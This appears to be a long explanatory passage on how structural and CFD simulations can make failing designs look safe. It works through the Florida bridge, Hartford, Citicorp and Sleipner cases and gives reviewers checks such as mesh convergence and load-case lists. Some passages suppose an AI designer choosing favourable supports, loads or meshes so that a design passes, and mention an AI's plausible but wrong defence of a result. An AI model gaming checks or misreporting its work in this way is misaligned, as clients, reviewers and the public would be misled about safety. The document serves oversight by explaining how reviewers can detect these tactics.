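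FIGG had built four computer models. Two were 2D models, one of the finished bridge with both spans and one of the main span during transport. The other two were detailed 3D models of the main span alone, made in the program LUSAS. In one, the span rested freely on its two piers, as it did on the day of the collapse. In the other, it was fixed at the north pier to imitate the finished bridge. For the joints, FIGG used the larger force from the two LUSAS models and ignored the 2D ones.

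The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collapse with help from the Federal Highway Administration, whose engineers built four new models of the span as it stood that day. NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) gives the sliding forces in kips (1 kip is 1,000 pounds-force, or about 4.4 kN). Each joint is named after the two members that meet there.

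| Joint | Force used in the design | FIGG's unused model of the finished bridge | Four federal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (south end) | 1,368 | 2,683 | 2,476–2,549 |
| 2/3 | 1,474 | 2,719 | 2,570–2,660 |
| 10/11 | 133 | 2,077 | 1,254–1,504 |
| 11/12 (failed) | 978 | 1,990 | 1,806–1,846 |

FIGG underestimated the demand on the failed joint by about 850 kips, or 46%. At joint 10/11, where the same sloping member met the canopy, the design force was 91% too low. FIGG's own files contained the correct order of magnitude throughout.

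Nobody has established why FIGG did not use it. An investigator told a public meeting that the choice was "for reasons unexplained", according to Engineering News-Record (2019). A FIGG engineer gave investigators a partial reason, saying the team relied on LUSAS because they thought the program better represented the area around the joint, and because the LUSAS model included all the steel rods and cables that compress the concrete. Engineers often prefer a more detailed model, and nothing in the investigation suggests that FIGG was trying to hide a weak joint.

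The disagreement between the models should still have stopped the design. The flat model of the finished bridge and the LUSAS model with the fixed pier described nearly the same situation, so NTSB would have expected the flat model to give a similar or smaller force, but it gave about twice as much. One of the models had to be wrong, or the difference at least needed an explanation, and the calculations gave none. They also included so little detail about the stage at which the bridge collapsed that the federal engineers could not find the exact source of the low forces.

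FIGG made a second error, in the capacity. The calculation for the joint at the south end shows how it worked. The steel across that joint had an area of 4.80 square inches and a strength of 60 kips per square inch, and FIGG put the clamping force at 1,275 kips. With the standard reduction factor of 0.9, this gives:

Capacity = 0.9 × (4.80 × 60 + 1,275) = 1,407 kips

Utilisation = 1,368 / 1,407 = 0.97

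With a demand of about 2,500 kips, as in the federal models, the utilisation of this joint is almost 1.8. The real figure was higher, because FIGG's clamping force was too large. Designers multiply the weight of a bridge by 1.25 when they calculate demand, to leave a safety margin. FIGG used the same multiplied weight for the clamping force, and added the weight of pedestrians who might not be there. This was reckless because the clamping force holds the joint together, so the extra weight made the joint seem stronger than it was. As a result, FIGG's capacities for the two end joints were about 20% higher than in the federal calculation.

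In the calculations, the south joint was even more overloaded than the one that failed. It survived because it sat in a thicker block of concrete, which gave it strength FIGG had not planned.

FIGG blamed the builder, which had not roughened the concrete at the joint to increase friction. The NTSB found that FIGG's plans were inconsistent about where to roughen the concrete, and that the joint would have been too weak even if the builder had roughened it.

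### A review that left out the joints

Florida seems to have required the right kind of review for a bridge of this type. An outside firm had to verify the design with different programs and processes instead of just checking the designer's calculations. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the review, but in June 2016 the state told it to hire an outside firm. FIGG then had to find the money and time for a review it had not budgeted for.

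The engineering firm Louis Berger offered to do the work for $110,000 in ten weeks. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned that a lower fee might mean less effort, but then accepted $61,000 and seven weeks for the same scope.

Louis Berger's engineer built a new finite-element model in a different program, as the rules required. The model covered the finished bridge as a single structure but not the stages of construction, and the engineer never analysed the joints. He later told investigators that he had suggested analysing them, but that FIGG had not agreed to the necessary budget and time. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reduced the scope in the contract. Louis Berger nevertheless certified the plans in signed letters.

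The joint check that the reviewing engineer left out would probably have taken little extra work. The engineer's model already gave the force in each sloping member. The engineer could have split that force into horizontal and vertical parts with a line of trigonometry, then compared the result with the steel on the drawings. In the federal recalculation, four engineers each used different software, and three of the four models were two-dimensional. Their results for the failed joint were within about 2% of each other, which suggests that a simple model would have been enough.

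The state also missed chances to notice. It had turned down Louis Berger's 2013 application to do this type of work, but a technical error put the firm on the state's online list of qualified reviewers. The state let FIGG submit its nearly finished plans without the required review documents. The manual required a thorough review but did not specifically require reviewers to check the forces at every joint. The NTSB concluded that such a requirement might have prevented the collapse.

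Cracks then appeared at the joint on 24 February, as soon as the span had to carry its own weight, and grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers usually accept. FIGG repeatedly told the other firms that the cracks were not a safety problem. The road below was still open when the span fell, 19 days after the first crack and just after workers had tightened the rods in the sloping member on FIGG's instructions. In a statement quoted by Engineering News-Record, the NTSB's vice chairman blamed "group think". Every organisation seemed to assume that anything the responsible engineer approved had to be fine.

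### What would be different with an AI designer

In both cases, engineers who worked from the drawings found a large error without advanced mathematics once they calculated the right quantity. The Japanese reviewers mostly read documents without recalculating anything. The Florida reviewer built an independent model but still missed a joint that had to resist nearly twice the force FIGG had designed it for. So a rule that requires an independent analysis also has to name the joints, load cases and construction stages that the analysis must cover. The reviewer has to choose them from the drawings, because a designer's list may leave out the weakest part of the design.

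AI designers would probably put reviewers under more pressure. Aneha's reviewers already had more pages than they could read, and AI agents can produce an analysis and its report in minutes. A client who gets a design that quickly and cheaply will be reluctant to pay for seven weeks of review, let alone ten.

Aneha also risked losing his licence and going to prison. Those risks did not stop him, but they presumably deter many others, and no court can send an AI system to prison. Human engineers and companies would still be liable for what they sign. That wouldn't give the AI designer a reason to be honest, though it would give them a reason to check its work.

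An AI designer could also repeat the same flaw in many more places. The Japanese authorities had to trace 204 projects by Aneha, who had only a small office. Thousands of firms might use the same AI model, and if it tended to choose favourable supports, that flaw would appear in all their designs. A repeated flaw is easier to find by sampling, though, as the Aneha figures show, as long as the firms compare their results.

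An AI designer could be easier to check than a person because its simulations can be recorded automatically. Investigators learned about FIGG's unused model because the firm had kept it, and they had to ask an engineer years later why he had preferred another. A client can require the computer system to log every simulation an AI designer runs, where the AI cannot edit or delete the records. The reviewer can then see that one model gave 1,990 kips and another 978, and insist on an explanation before approving the smaller number. The reviewer also needs to check that explanation, because Claude's defence of the graphene result was plausible but wrong, and FIGG's engineers were just as confident about the cracks.

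## How much can loads, supports and material values change the answer?

Physical assumptions can change a result by more than half, as the different screw models for Wilke's shelf bracket showed. Wrong assumptions are also hard to notice, because refining the mesh doesn't reveal them.

### Three ways to pass a failing beam

The 6 m steel beam with hinged ends has a utilisation of 1.09, so it fails. Three of the rows below change one assumption each, and the last row changes all three.

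| Model | Largest moment | Stress | Utilisation | What the reviewer compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beam | 90 kNm | 257 MPa | 1.09 | – |
| Ends clamped | 60 kNm | 171 MPa | 0.73 | Joint drawing |
| Maintenance load of 3 kN/m left out | 76.5 kNm | 219 MPa | 0.93 | Client's requirements, loading code |
| Steel of 275 MPa instead of 235 MPa | 90 kNm | 257 MPa | 0.94 | Grade on the drawing, mill certificate |
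| All three changes | 51 kNm | 146 MPa | 0.53 | All of the above |

The solver reports no error for any of these models, because each describes a beam that somebody could build.

Clamping the ends moves the largest moment from midspan to the supports, where it is wL²/12 = 20 × 6²/12 = 60 kNm, and cuts the computed deflection to one fifth. Each end still pushes up with 60 kN, so adding up the support forces doesn't reveal the change. But the results now include the 60 kNm moment at each end, and the joint drawing shows whether the joint could carry it. Bolts through the beam's thin vertical web usually let the end rotate. A joint that resists rotation normally also has welds or bolts at the top and bottom edges.

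Partial clamping is harder to judge. Every real hinge resists rotation a little, and this beam passes if each support supplies 7.75 kNm, or 13% of the full clamping moment. A designer could honestly claim that much, and the reviewer should then ask for proof that the joint and the column behind it can carry the moment.

Without the maintenance load, the support forces total 102 kN instead of 120 kN. They still balance the loads in the model, so the reviewer has to calculate the expected total from the client's requirements, not from the loads listed in the supplied analysis.

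The wrong steel grade changes the stress limit but not the calculated stress or deflection, because both grades are equally stiff. The drawing specifies the grade, and a mill certificate, the steelmaker's test record for a batch, shows whether the delivered steel meets it. Mills aim above the minimum strength, so a batch sold as 235 MPa steel may well test at 275 MPa. The designer still can't use 275 MPa, because design rules rely on the guaranteed minimum and one test piece can't represent every beam in the batch. For a pressure vessel that runs hot, the reviewer also needs the steel's strength at the operating temperature, which is lower than its strength at room temperature.

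Safety factors are not meant to cover such errors. European codes normally multiply permanent loads, such as self-weight, by 1.35 and variable loads, such as snow or people, by 1.50. *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode: Basis of structural and geotechnical design’* (Formichi, 2025) reports that these factors on average meet a reliability target equivalent to about one failure in 14,000 over 50 years. The code explicitly makes no allowance for gross human errors. If a designer slimmed the beam until it just passed with clamped ends, its real utilisation with hinged ends would be 90/60 = 1.5, enough to cancel the larger factor.

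### The missing bracing at Hartford

Supports inside a structure matter as much as those at its ends. On 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center arena in Connecticut collapsed under snow. The arena was empty, but 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there a few hours earlier. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, and measured about 91 by 110 m.

The bars in the top layer were in compression, and a slender bar in compression can buckle, or bow sideways and give way. For an ideal bar, this happens at a force of

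P = π²EI/L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I measures how well the cross-section resists bending, and L is the distance between the points that hold the bar straight. Doubling L cuts the capacity by 75%.

The designers assumed that diagonal members held each 9.14 m bar at its midpoint, which made L 4.57 m. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* explains that this was wrong for the outer bars because the diagonals lay in the same sloping plane as the bars, so they stopped the bars from moving within that plane but not out of it. The diagonals also met the bars some distance below, through a flexible connection. Martin (1999), in *Hartford Civic Center Arena Roof Collapse*, gives the allowable forces for the original design and the roof as built, converted here from pounds, and the overloads that investigators calculated.

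| Top-layer bars | Allowable force assumed | Allowable force as built | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| East and west edges | 712 kN | 69 kN | 852% |
| North and south edges | 823 kN | 262 kN | 213% |
| Most interior bars | 2,780 kN | 1,615 kN | 72% |

On the north and south edges of the roof, the bars' assumed capacity was 3.1 times their real capacity, and they were carrying 3.1 times the load they should have been. In the interior, both ratios were 1.7. The bracing assumption therefore seems to explain nearly all of the overload. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) reports that the weight on the roof that night was only about half of what it should have been able to carry.

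The computer model couldn't reveal the problem because it left out the intermediate members and applied the roof load only at the main joints. The city also skipped the outside review it usually required for projects of this size. A reviewer with the joint drawings could have seen that nothing stopped each midpoint from moving sideways. Adding up the steel on the drawings would also have shown that the frame weighed 1.10 kPa (kilonewtons per square metre), not the 0.86 the designers had assumed.

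The sag of the finished frame was another check on the analysis. It was twice the predicted amount, but the engineers said such differences were to be expected. If an analysis falsely treated a beam's ends as clamped, the beam would sag five times as far as predicted, but this could only be measured after the beam was built.

Not everyone accepts this explanation of the collapse. *Torsional Buckling Study of Hartford Coliseum* (Loomis, Loomis and colleagues, 1980) concluded that the bars had most likely failed by twisting, which their cross-shaped section made them prone to. A consultant to the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld. If the bars did twist, the reviewer would have needed to check which kinds of buckling the analysis covered, as well as the midpoint bracing.

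### Load cases that nobody ran

A reviewer can find a wrong support in the model, but a missing load case leaves no trace in the results of the other cases. The solver treats each case separately, with its own forces F in the equation KU = F, so a correct result for snow doesn't reveal that the wind load is missing.

The list of cases is long because codes don't just add every load at its maximum. The heaviest snow and the strongest wind rarely arrive together. In the basic European combination, which Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe* sets out, one variable load leads and the others count for less:

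1.35 × permanent loads + 1.50 × leading variable load + 1.50 × ψ₀ × each other variable load

The reduction factor ψ₀ depends on the type of load. The analyst has to treat each variable load as the leading one in turn, and may need to repeat this for several wind directions and construction stages.

Some cases look redundant. The American combinations in LibreTexts' *Load Combinations for Structural Design* include one with wind and 1.2 times the dead load (the structure's own weight), and another with the same wind and only 0.9 times the dead load. Less weight sounds safer, but weight also holds a roof down. Suppose that a roof weighs 0.60 kN/m² and the wind sucks it upwards with 0.65 kN/m²:

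1.2 × 0.60 − 0.65 = +0.07 (the roof stays down)

0.9 × 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.11 (the roof lifts unless something anchors it)

If the second case is missing, all the remaining results show that the roof needs no anchors. FIGG made a related error on the Florida bridge when it multiplied the weight by a load factor and counted the result as clamping force.

Even when every load has been listed, designers still have to choose how to apply them. European designers may treat a structure's self-weight as a single load and multiply all of it by 1.35, including any part that counteracts the rest. Formichi works through a beam in which part of the weight reduces the bending caused by the rest. Multiplying only the harmful part by 1.35 gives a design moment 68% higher than multiplying everything. In another example the difference is 6%. Formichi therefore warns that the simplification needs engineering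 judgement and can be unsafe.

A reviewer can start by checking the list of load cases against the loading standard. The American one, ASCE's *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*, covers dead and live loads, soil, flood, tsunami, snow, rain, ice, earthquakes, wind and fire. The reviewer can ask for a reason wherever the supplied analysis has no load case for one of these. Site data, such as local wind and snow values and the ground investigation, then determine the sizes of the loads. Maintenance loads and construction stages have to come from the client's requirements and the builder's plans.

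The edition of the design standard also matters. STRUCTURE magazine's *ASCE 7-22 Flat Roof Snow Load Versus Minimum Snow Load* notes that the current American standard changed both the snow loads and the load combinations, so taking one from each edition can give a wrong total. Britain will withdraw the older Eurocodes on 30 March 2028. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026) permits mixing them with the new generation, but only with care and if the result is no less reliable.

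### The diagonal winds on the Citicorp tower

The code's list may be too short for an unusual structure. The 59-storey Citicorp tower in New York, completed in 1977, stands on a central core and four huge columns, one at the middle of each side, because a church occupied one corner of the site. Large V-shaped braces carry the wind forces to these columns. The city's code required a calculation only for wind blowing straight at a face.

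In 1978, after a student's phone call, the tower's structural engineer, William LeMessurier, also checked diagonal winds. Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, reports that they raised the force in half of the braces by 40%. This mattered because the builder had replaced the welded joints with bolted ones. The bolts only had to resist the wind's pull minus the compression from the building's weight, which doesn't change with the wind. If the pull is 100 and the weight offsets 75 of it, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises to 140, they carry 65, which matches the 160% increase that Morgenstern gives for the bolts.

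LeMessurier calculated that if the machine that damped the tower's swaying lost power, a storm with a one-in-16 chance of occurring in any year could bring the tower down. Welders secretly reinforced the joints at night.

Later work has cast doubt on the danger. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) analysed a similar tower in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, using wind-tunnel data from 500 pressure sensors, each read 1,000 times a second. They found that diagonal winds were less demanding than winds on a face. The utilisation of the lowest braces was 0.53 for diagonal winds and 0.72 for face winds, and the forces in the legs were 20 to 30% lower for diagonal winds.

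Duthinh suggests in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads* that the alarm came from the reasoning behind a sketch LeMessurier showed in a 1995 lecture. In the sketch, a diagonal wind doubled the force in some braces. That would be right if the full wind load hit two faces at the same moment and stayed constant, but real gusts don't peak on both faces together. The tower's 1975 wind-tunnel tests, which included the surrounding buildings, had also given larger overturning moments for face winds than for diagonal winds.

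NIST's *Blown Away* concludes that if the tower was safe in face winds, it was also safe in diagonal winds and did not need strengthening. But the bolts might have been too weak for any strong wind. Park and colleagues chose their own member sizes and did not analyse the actual bolts, and Morgenstern reports that the design team had left out a safety factor when sizing those bolts. Duthinh notes that the American standard now applies 75% of the wind load to each of two faces when both are loaded together. For a brace whose force doubles under two full loads, that still gives 1.5 times the force from one face, so an engineer who relied on this simple rule would have to check the diagonal case.

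According to Engineers Ireland, outsiders couldn't settle the matter for decades because LeMessurier released neither the internal report on the tower's weaknesses nor the wind-tunnel tests. ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025), a review of a new book on the case, still repeats the older account's high odds of collapse and doesn't mention the NIST work.

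An AI designer that ran only face winds on such a tower would have followed the 1970 code, so the omission would be weak evidence about its intentions. The reviewer would still have good reason to ask for the diagonal case and the raw wind-tunnel data, since a summary of peak values does not show whether the peaks coincide.

### Air speeds and temperatures

Flow and thermal models depend on their boundary conditions in the same way. Suppose a processor gives off 100 W through a finned heat sink with a surface area of 0.08 m². The surrounding air can reach 40 °C, and the processor must stay below 85 °C. The contact between the processor and the heat sink has a thermal resistance of 0.10 K/W, so it adds 0.10 degrees for every watt. The heat-transfer coefficient is 30 W/m²K, which means that each square metre of the heat sink passes 30 W to the air for every degree of temperature difference.

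T = 40 + 100 × [0.10 + 1/(30 × 0.08)] = 40 + 10 + 41.7 = 91.7 °C

The design fails, but it would pass at 81.7 °C if the model treated the contact as perfect, at 76.7 °C if it set the air temperature to 25 °C, or at 81.3 °C if it used a heat transfer coefficient of 40. When a CFD program calculates the coefficient, the result depends largely on the inlet speed. In turbulent flow the coefficient grows roughly with the speed to the power of 0.8, so an inlet speed about 25% too high would be enough to make the design pass.

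The reviewer can take the air temperature from the product specification or local climate records. The fan maker's data sheet gives the air flow at each pressure drop, and the reviewer can divide that flow by the area of the opening to get the inlet speed. For the contact between the two parts, the reviewer needs the data sheet for the paste or pad and the clamping pressure on the assembly drawing.

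Analysts usually fix the pressure at the outlet and have to assume a temperature for any air that flows back in. If the outlet is too close to the last hot component, swirling air may re-enter the model at too low a temperature. The reviewer can check the raw results for inward flow at the outlet, then ask for a run with the outlet further downstream.

The surroundings can matter just as much outdoors. *Assessment of wind energy potential of buildings by CFD simulation* (2026) found that wind sped up by a factor of 3.4 between towers in a dense city block, compared with at most 2.0 in an earlier simulation of a gap between twin towers. Wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, so a factor of 3.4 produces almost three times the pressure that a factor of 2.0 does. The sites differ, and the 2026 model was off by about 18% on average against a year of measurements, but a reviewer should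 still compare the modelled surroundings with a site survey.

### Where no document gives the value

For some assumptions, no outside document gives the correct value. Drawings don't normally show how much a nominal hinge resists turning, and few specifications give the turbulence of the air at an inlet, although more turbulence usually improves cooling. The heat-transfer coefficient of a new shape has to come from a test, a simulation or a published formula for a similar shape. In these cases the reviewer can check whether a value is plausible but not whether it is right. The reviewer can still vary the value across its plausible range to see whether the verdict depends on it.

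If neither the national rules nor the code provides a value, the Eurocodes allow the relevant authority to specify one or the parties to agree on one for the project. BSI's text also assumes that suitably qualified and experienced people make the design, which is a reason not to leave such choices to an AI designer. The client and reviewer can instead agree on the uncertain values in writing before the first run, as the stent researchers did with their scoring rule. For the beam, they would record that the ends count as hinged. Any support stiffness added after a run has given 1.09 would then need to be justified by a calculation for the joint.

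## How can the mesh and the solver settings hide a failure?

Even when the loads, supports and materials are right, a coarse mesh or a poor solver setting can make a design look safer than it is. These errors are usually easier to catch than a wrong support, because they show up when someone refines the mesh or changes the setting. In 1991 a Norwegian gas platform sank partly because its designers used a mesh that was too coarse and distorted at the most heavily loaded joints.

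### Why a coarse mesh misses the peak

Stress tends to peak where the shape changes, such as at the edge of a hole. Most elements let stress vary little or not at all across their width, so they replace a steep peak with something closer to an average.

A small round hole in a wide plate under tension shows the size of the effect. If the hole has radius a, the stress at a distance r from its centre, measured across the direction of pull, is

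σ/σ₀ = 1 + a²/(2r²) + 3a⁴/(2r⁴)

where σ₀ is the stress far from the hole. At the edge, r equals a and the stress is three times σ₀. Suppose that the program reports the stress at the centre of each element, and that this value is exactly right. If the first element is half a radius wide, its centre is a quarter of a radius from the edge, and the reported peak is 1.93 instead of 3. Halving the element raises it to 2.33, and halving it again to 2.62. Many programs extrapolate from points inside the element to its edge, which reduces the error but does not remove it.

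Coarse meshes also tend to be too stiff, because each element can bend only into simple shapes. The error can be in the opposite direction, for example next to a load applied at a single point, so a coarse mesh does not prove that the result is favourable.

### The loss of Sleipner A

Norwegian Contractors built the concrete base of the Sleipner A platform for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. The base was 110 m high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. There were small triangular gaps, called tricells, where the cells met. These were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to hold back the water from the dry cells next to them.

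On 23 August 1991, the crew was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. They heard a loud bang, and water rushed into one of the shafts faster than the pumps could remove it. All 22 people on board escaped before the base sank, 18 minutes after the bang. It broke up on the way down and caused a magnitude 3 tremor. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the cost of the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million.

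Statoil's investigators considered 24 other causes before settling on the tricell walls and joints. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the designers had divided the structure into 23,000 elements, and at the tricells the model's values for shear force, which tends to slide one part of a wall past the next, were only 53% of the correct ones. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that Norwegian Contractors' inquiry reached the same main conclusion and that tests on eight full-scale sections confirmed it.

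*Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) uses internal reports and interviews to reconstruct the series of reasonable-looking decisions that made the mesh worse. The design team had made the walls thinner to save weight, and then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. To shorten them, the team filled in the sharp corners with concrete. In the model, this added a triangular element at each corner and reduced the number of elements in the wall from six to four. Some of these were skewed by 13 or 26 degrees. According to the team's software handbook, results would generally be good up to 45 degrees.

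Veritec, an outside firm that verified the design, raised concerns about irregular elements in the mesh. The team had two consultants look into them. It left the irregular elements in the tricells and corrected some elsewhere, partly because an earlier platform had used elements like those in the tricells in another part of the structure. The mesh passed every later check by the builder, Veritec and Statoil.

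None of these reviews seems to have compared the computed shear force with a hand calculation. The water pushes evenly along the wall, and by symmetry each end carries half of the load, just as each end of the 6 m steel beam carries half of its 120 kN. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) works through a simplified tricell whose wall spans 5 m. The wall failed under about 65 m of water, a pressure of roughly 650 kPa, so the shear force at each end, per metre of height, was about

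V = pL/2 = 650 × 5/2 ≈ 1,600 kN

A model that gave 53% of the correct value would have reported about 860 kN. A reviewer could have seen that almost half the load was missing without knowing anything about skewed elements.

NAFEMS also modelled the tricell with a coarse mesh of distorted elements like the original ones, and the shear force calculated from the stresses was 62% off at the end of the wall. The nodal forces gave the exact shear force however coarse the mesh, because they always balance the applied load. Stresses inside ordinary elements balance it only approximately. The solver's output can therefore contain the correct shear force even when the reported stresses are badly wrong, and a reviewer with the raw results can find it by adding up the nodal forces at a critical section, without rerunning the simulation.

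Calculating the shear force correctly might still not have saved the platform, because the designers also overestimated the wall's strength. The formula in the Norwegian concrete code predicted failure at a depth of 120 m. When Collins and colleagues analysed the wall with a better model of how concrete cracks, they got 62 m, close to the 65 m at which it actually failed. The wall needed to survive 70 m during the operation, or 105 m with its safety factor of 1.5.

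The reinforcement was also badly detailed. The steel bars with flat heads that crossed each joint were about half a metre too short. The smaller bars that resist shear, called stirrups, stopped just below the place where the wall broke. Longer headed bars or more stirrups would have let the wall withstand about 20 m more depth, which would probably have been enough for the operation but not for the required safety factor. Statoil's investigators concluded that the joint would have needed a separate in-depth analysis even if the main model had given the right forces.

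A professor in Trondheim told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have noticed the mistake. Wackers argues that there was no error in the design work as the engineers experienced it, because they broke no rule and each choice passed review. Both have a point, but "no error" is too strong, because the model gave only about half of a force that can be calculated with simple statics. Wackers' account does show why a bad mesh is weak evidence of intent. The Sleipner team could have justified every element from a handbook or an earlier project, and so could an AI designer that had chosen the same mesh on purpose.

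Statoil could not wait for engineers to find and fix every flaw in the software, because the gas field stood to lose perhaps $1 million a day. The designers therefore used hand methods from 20 years earlier for the replacement, which did not sink. Builders had finished most of it by the time the new computer results arrived. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997) also called for commercial software to warn users automatically about risks of error.

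Limited computing power explains much of the original mesh but would be a poor reason for using a similar one today. When an analysis is as quick as Wilke's, an AI designer can usually solve a part on several meshes, so reviewers should ask why a supplied analysis shows only one.

### Three meshes that pass and a design that fails

Solving on several meshes helps only if someone interprets the results properly. Suppose that a part has a stress limit of 205 MPa and the AI designer supplies three runs, each with elements half the size of those in the last:

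| Element size | Peak stress | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 170 MPa | 0.83 |
| 2 mm | 190 MPa | 0.93 |
| 1 mm | 200 MPa | 0.98 |

Every run passes, and the last refinement changed the stress by only 5%. But the stress is still rising, and the pattern of the increases gives a rough estimate of the value it will converge to.

The method assumes that the error is proportional to hᵖ, where h is the element size and p is the order of convergence. With p = 1, halving the elements halves the error, and with p = 2 it cuts the error to a quarter. If f₁ is the result on the finest mesh, f₂ and f₃ are the results on the coarser ones, and r is the ratio between successive element sizes (here 2), the observed order is

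p = ln[(f₂ − f₃)/(f₁ − f₂)] / ln r = ln(20/10) / ln 2 = 1

Richardson extrapolation then estimates the result for infinitely small elements. Lewis Fry Richardson introduced it in a 1910 paper that applied it to the stresses in a masonry dam.

f₀ = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1) = 200 + 10/1 = 210 MPa

The utilisation is 210/205 = 1.02, so the design fails.

The extrapolated value is itself an estimate, so analysts often report an error band around the finest result instead. Patrick Roache proposed the usual measure, the grid convergence index (GCI), in *Perspective*, to make mesh studies comparable with each other:

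GCI = 1.25 × |(f₁ − f₂)/f₁| / (rᵖ − 1) = 1.25 × 0.05/1 = 6.25%

The band runs from 187.5 to 212.5 MPa and includes the limit, so these runs do not support a claim that the part passes. The factor of 1.25 is a safety factor for studies with at least three meshes. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a CFD tutorial, recommends a factor of 3 for studies with only two, because the order of convergence, p, cannot be calculated from two meshes. An analyst who saw only the two finer runs and assumed p = 2 would extrapolate to 203 MPa and pass the part.

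The size of the last change can be misleading on its own. If the analyst had compared 1.1 mm elements with 1 mm elements, the same error pattern would have given 199 and 200 MPa, and the report could truthfully say that refining the mesh changed the stress by 0.5%. For this reason, the NPARC Alliance warns against using the plain difference as an error estimate. The GCI corrects for the small refinement by dividing the difference by rᵖ − 1, which is now only 0.1, and it again comes to 6.25%. Meshes this close together also make the result sensitive to small numerical disturbances. The Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* and the procedure issued with it therefore recommend a refinement ratio above 1.3.

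A reviewer should also check that the elements got smaller where the stress peaks. If the analyst refines only the rest of the part, the peak stress will hardly change, however many elements the model gains. The stent researchers rebuilt their mesh with elements of the same size to measure chance variation, but this method cannot reveal an error that all the meshes share.

### When the formulas break down

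The formulas apply only if the result settles towards a finite value. At a perfectly sharp inner corner it doesn't, because the stress in an elastic model grows without limit as the elements shrink. If the corner is square, each halving of the element size raises the computed peak by about 37%, so a first result of 170 MPa would be followed by 233 and then 320. Because the increases get larger, the observed order is negative, at about −0.5.

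Some versions of the method hide this. The procedure in the Journal of Fluids Engineering takes the absolute value when it calculates p. For these three results, it would give an order of about +0.5 and an extrapolated stress of about 550 MPa, which looks precise even though the stress has no limit. Before looking at the index, the reviewer should check that the differences between the three results are shrinking.

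Sharp corners often appear in a model because the analyst has removed a small fillet to simplify the geometry. The analyst may then dismiss the high stress there as an artefact of the model. The computed value is an artefact, but that doesn't show whether the stress in the real part is acceptable. If the drawing shows a 3 mm radius, a reviewer can check by restoring it and refining the mesh around it, because the stress at a rounded corner is finite.

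Results can also oscillate from one mesh to the next, even in honest work. In one example in the Journal of Fluids Engineering, turbulent flow over a step, the observed order ranged from 0.012 to 8.47 depending on where the analysts measured the speed. In a second example, with smooth flow, the results oscillated at 80% of the 22 points. A very high order is suspicious because it makes the GCI tiny. The Turbulence Modeling Resource, a reference site for flow models, caps the order at about 3 when it calculates the GCI and gives no GCI when results oscillate. Extrapolation also fails at shock waves, where the pressure jumps.

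The NPARC Alliance suggests testing whether the meshes are fine enough by checking that the GCI for the coarser pair is rᵖ times the GCI for the finer pair. With only three meshes, this test provides little evidence because p is calculated from the same three results. The ratio between the two sides therefore always equals f₁/f₂, which is 1.05 here and close to 1 in most studies. A fourth mesh provides a real test. For the part above, the formulas predict 205 MPa with 0.5 mm elements, and a clearly different result would mean the extrapolation to 210 MPa was unreliable.

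### Settings that smooth out a flow

In CFD, the analyst also chooses how the program calculates what flows from one cell to the next. The simplest method, a first-order upwind scheme, takes the value from the cell upstream. It is stable, but it spreads heat and momentum as if the fluid were much more conductive and viscous than it is. The artificial diffusivity is roughly uΔx/2, where u is the speed and Δx the cell size. For air moving at 2 m/s through 5 mm cells, that is 0.005 m²/s, more than 200 times the natural thermal diffusivity of air. Turbulence also spreads heat, so the effect is proportionally smaller in a turbulent flow, but it can still make a hot spot look cooler or a region of separated flow look smaller than it is.

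The Journal of Fluids Engineering calls the effect of first-order schemes on accuracy "devastating" and requires at least a second-order scheme. It treats schemes that switch between first and second order as first-order unless the analyst shows otherwise. A reviewer can find the scheme in the solver's input file and rerun the case with a second-order one. A mesh study can also expose the problem, because an observed order near 1 is inconsistent with a reported second-order scheme.

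The turbulence model matters most near walls, where it largely determines friction, heat transfer and the point of separation. Some models need very thin cells at the wall, while others use a formula, called a wall function, to bridge the layer of slow fluid there. Engineers express the height of the first cell as a dimensionless number, y⁺, which should be around 1 for models that need thin cells and usually above 30 for those that use wall functions. For air at 10 m/s, those values are heights of roughly 0.03 mm and 0.9 mm. A height in between can give a wrong heat-transfer coefficient without any warning. The reviewer can ask for a map of y⁺ on the hot surfaces and compare it with the range in the model's documentation.

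Rerunning the simulation with a second turbulence model shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of model, although competent teams also get different answers for the same flow. A good match with an old experiment offers limited reassurance because, according to the Journal of Fluids Engineering, success on a benchmark does not carry over to a different class of problem, especially when the model has adjustable parameters.

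A CFD solver improves its answer step by step, and the analyst decides when to stop, usually by checking the residuals, which measure how far the current answer is from satisfying the equations. The Journal of Fluids Engineering asks for residuals to fall by a factor of at least 1,000, and preferably 10,000, but notes that even this doesn't always ensure convergence. Suppose a processor's computed temperature starts at that of the surrounding air and is now rising by 0.05 °C per step, with each rise 1% smaller than the one before. The temperature looks steady, but it still has about 0.05/0.01 = 5 °C to go. If it is reported as 82 °C, it would end at about 87 °C, above the processor's limit of 85 °C. To check, the reviewer can continue the run from the supplied solution or compare the heat the processor gives off with the heat leaving the model. If the processor gives off 100 W and only 90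 W leaves, the run stopped too early.

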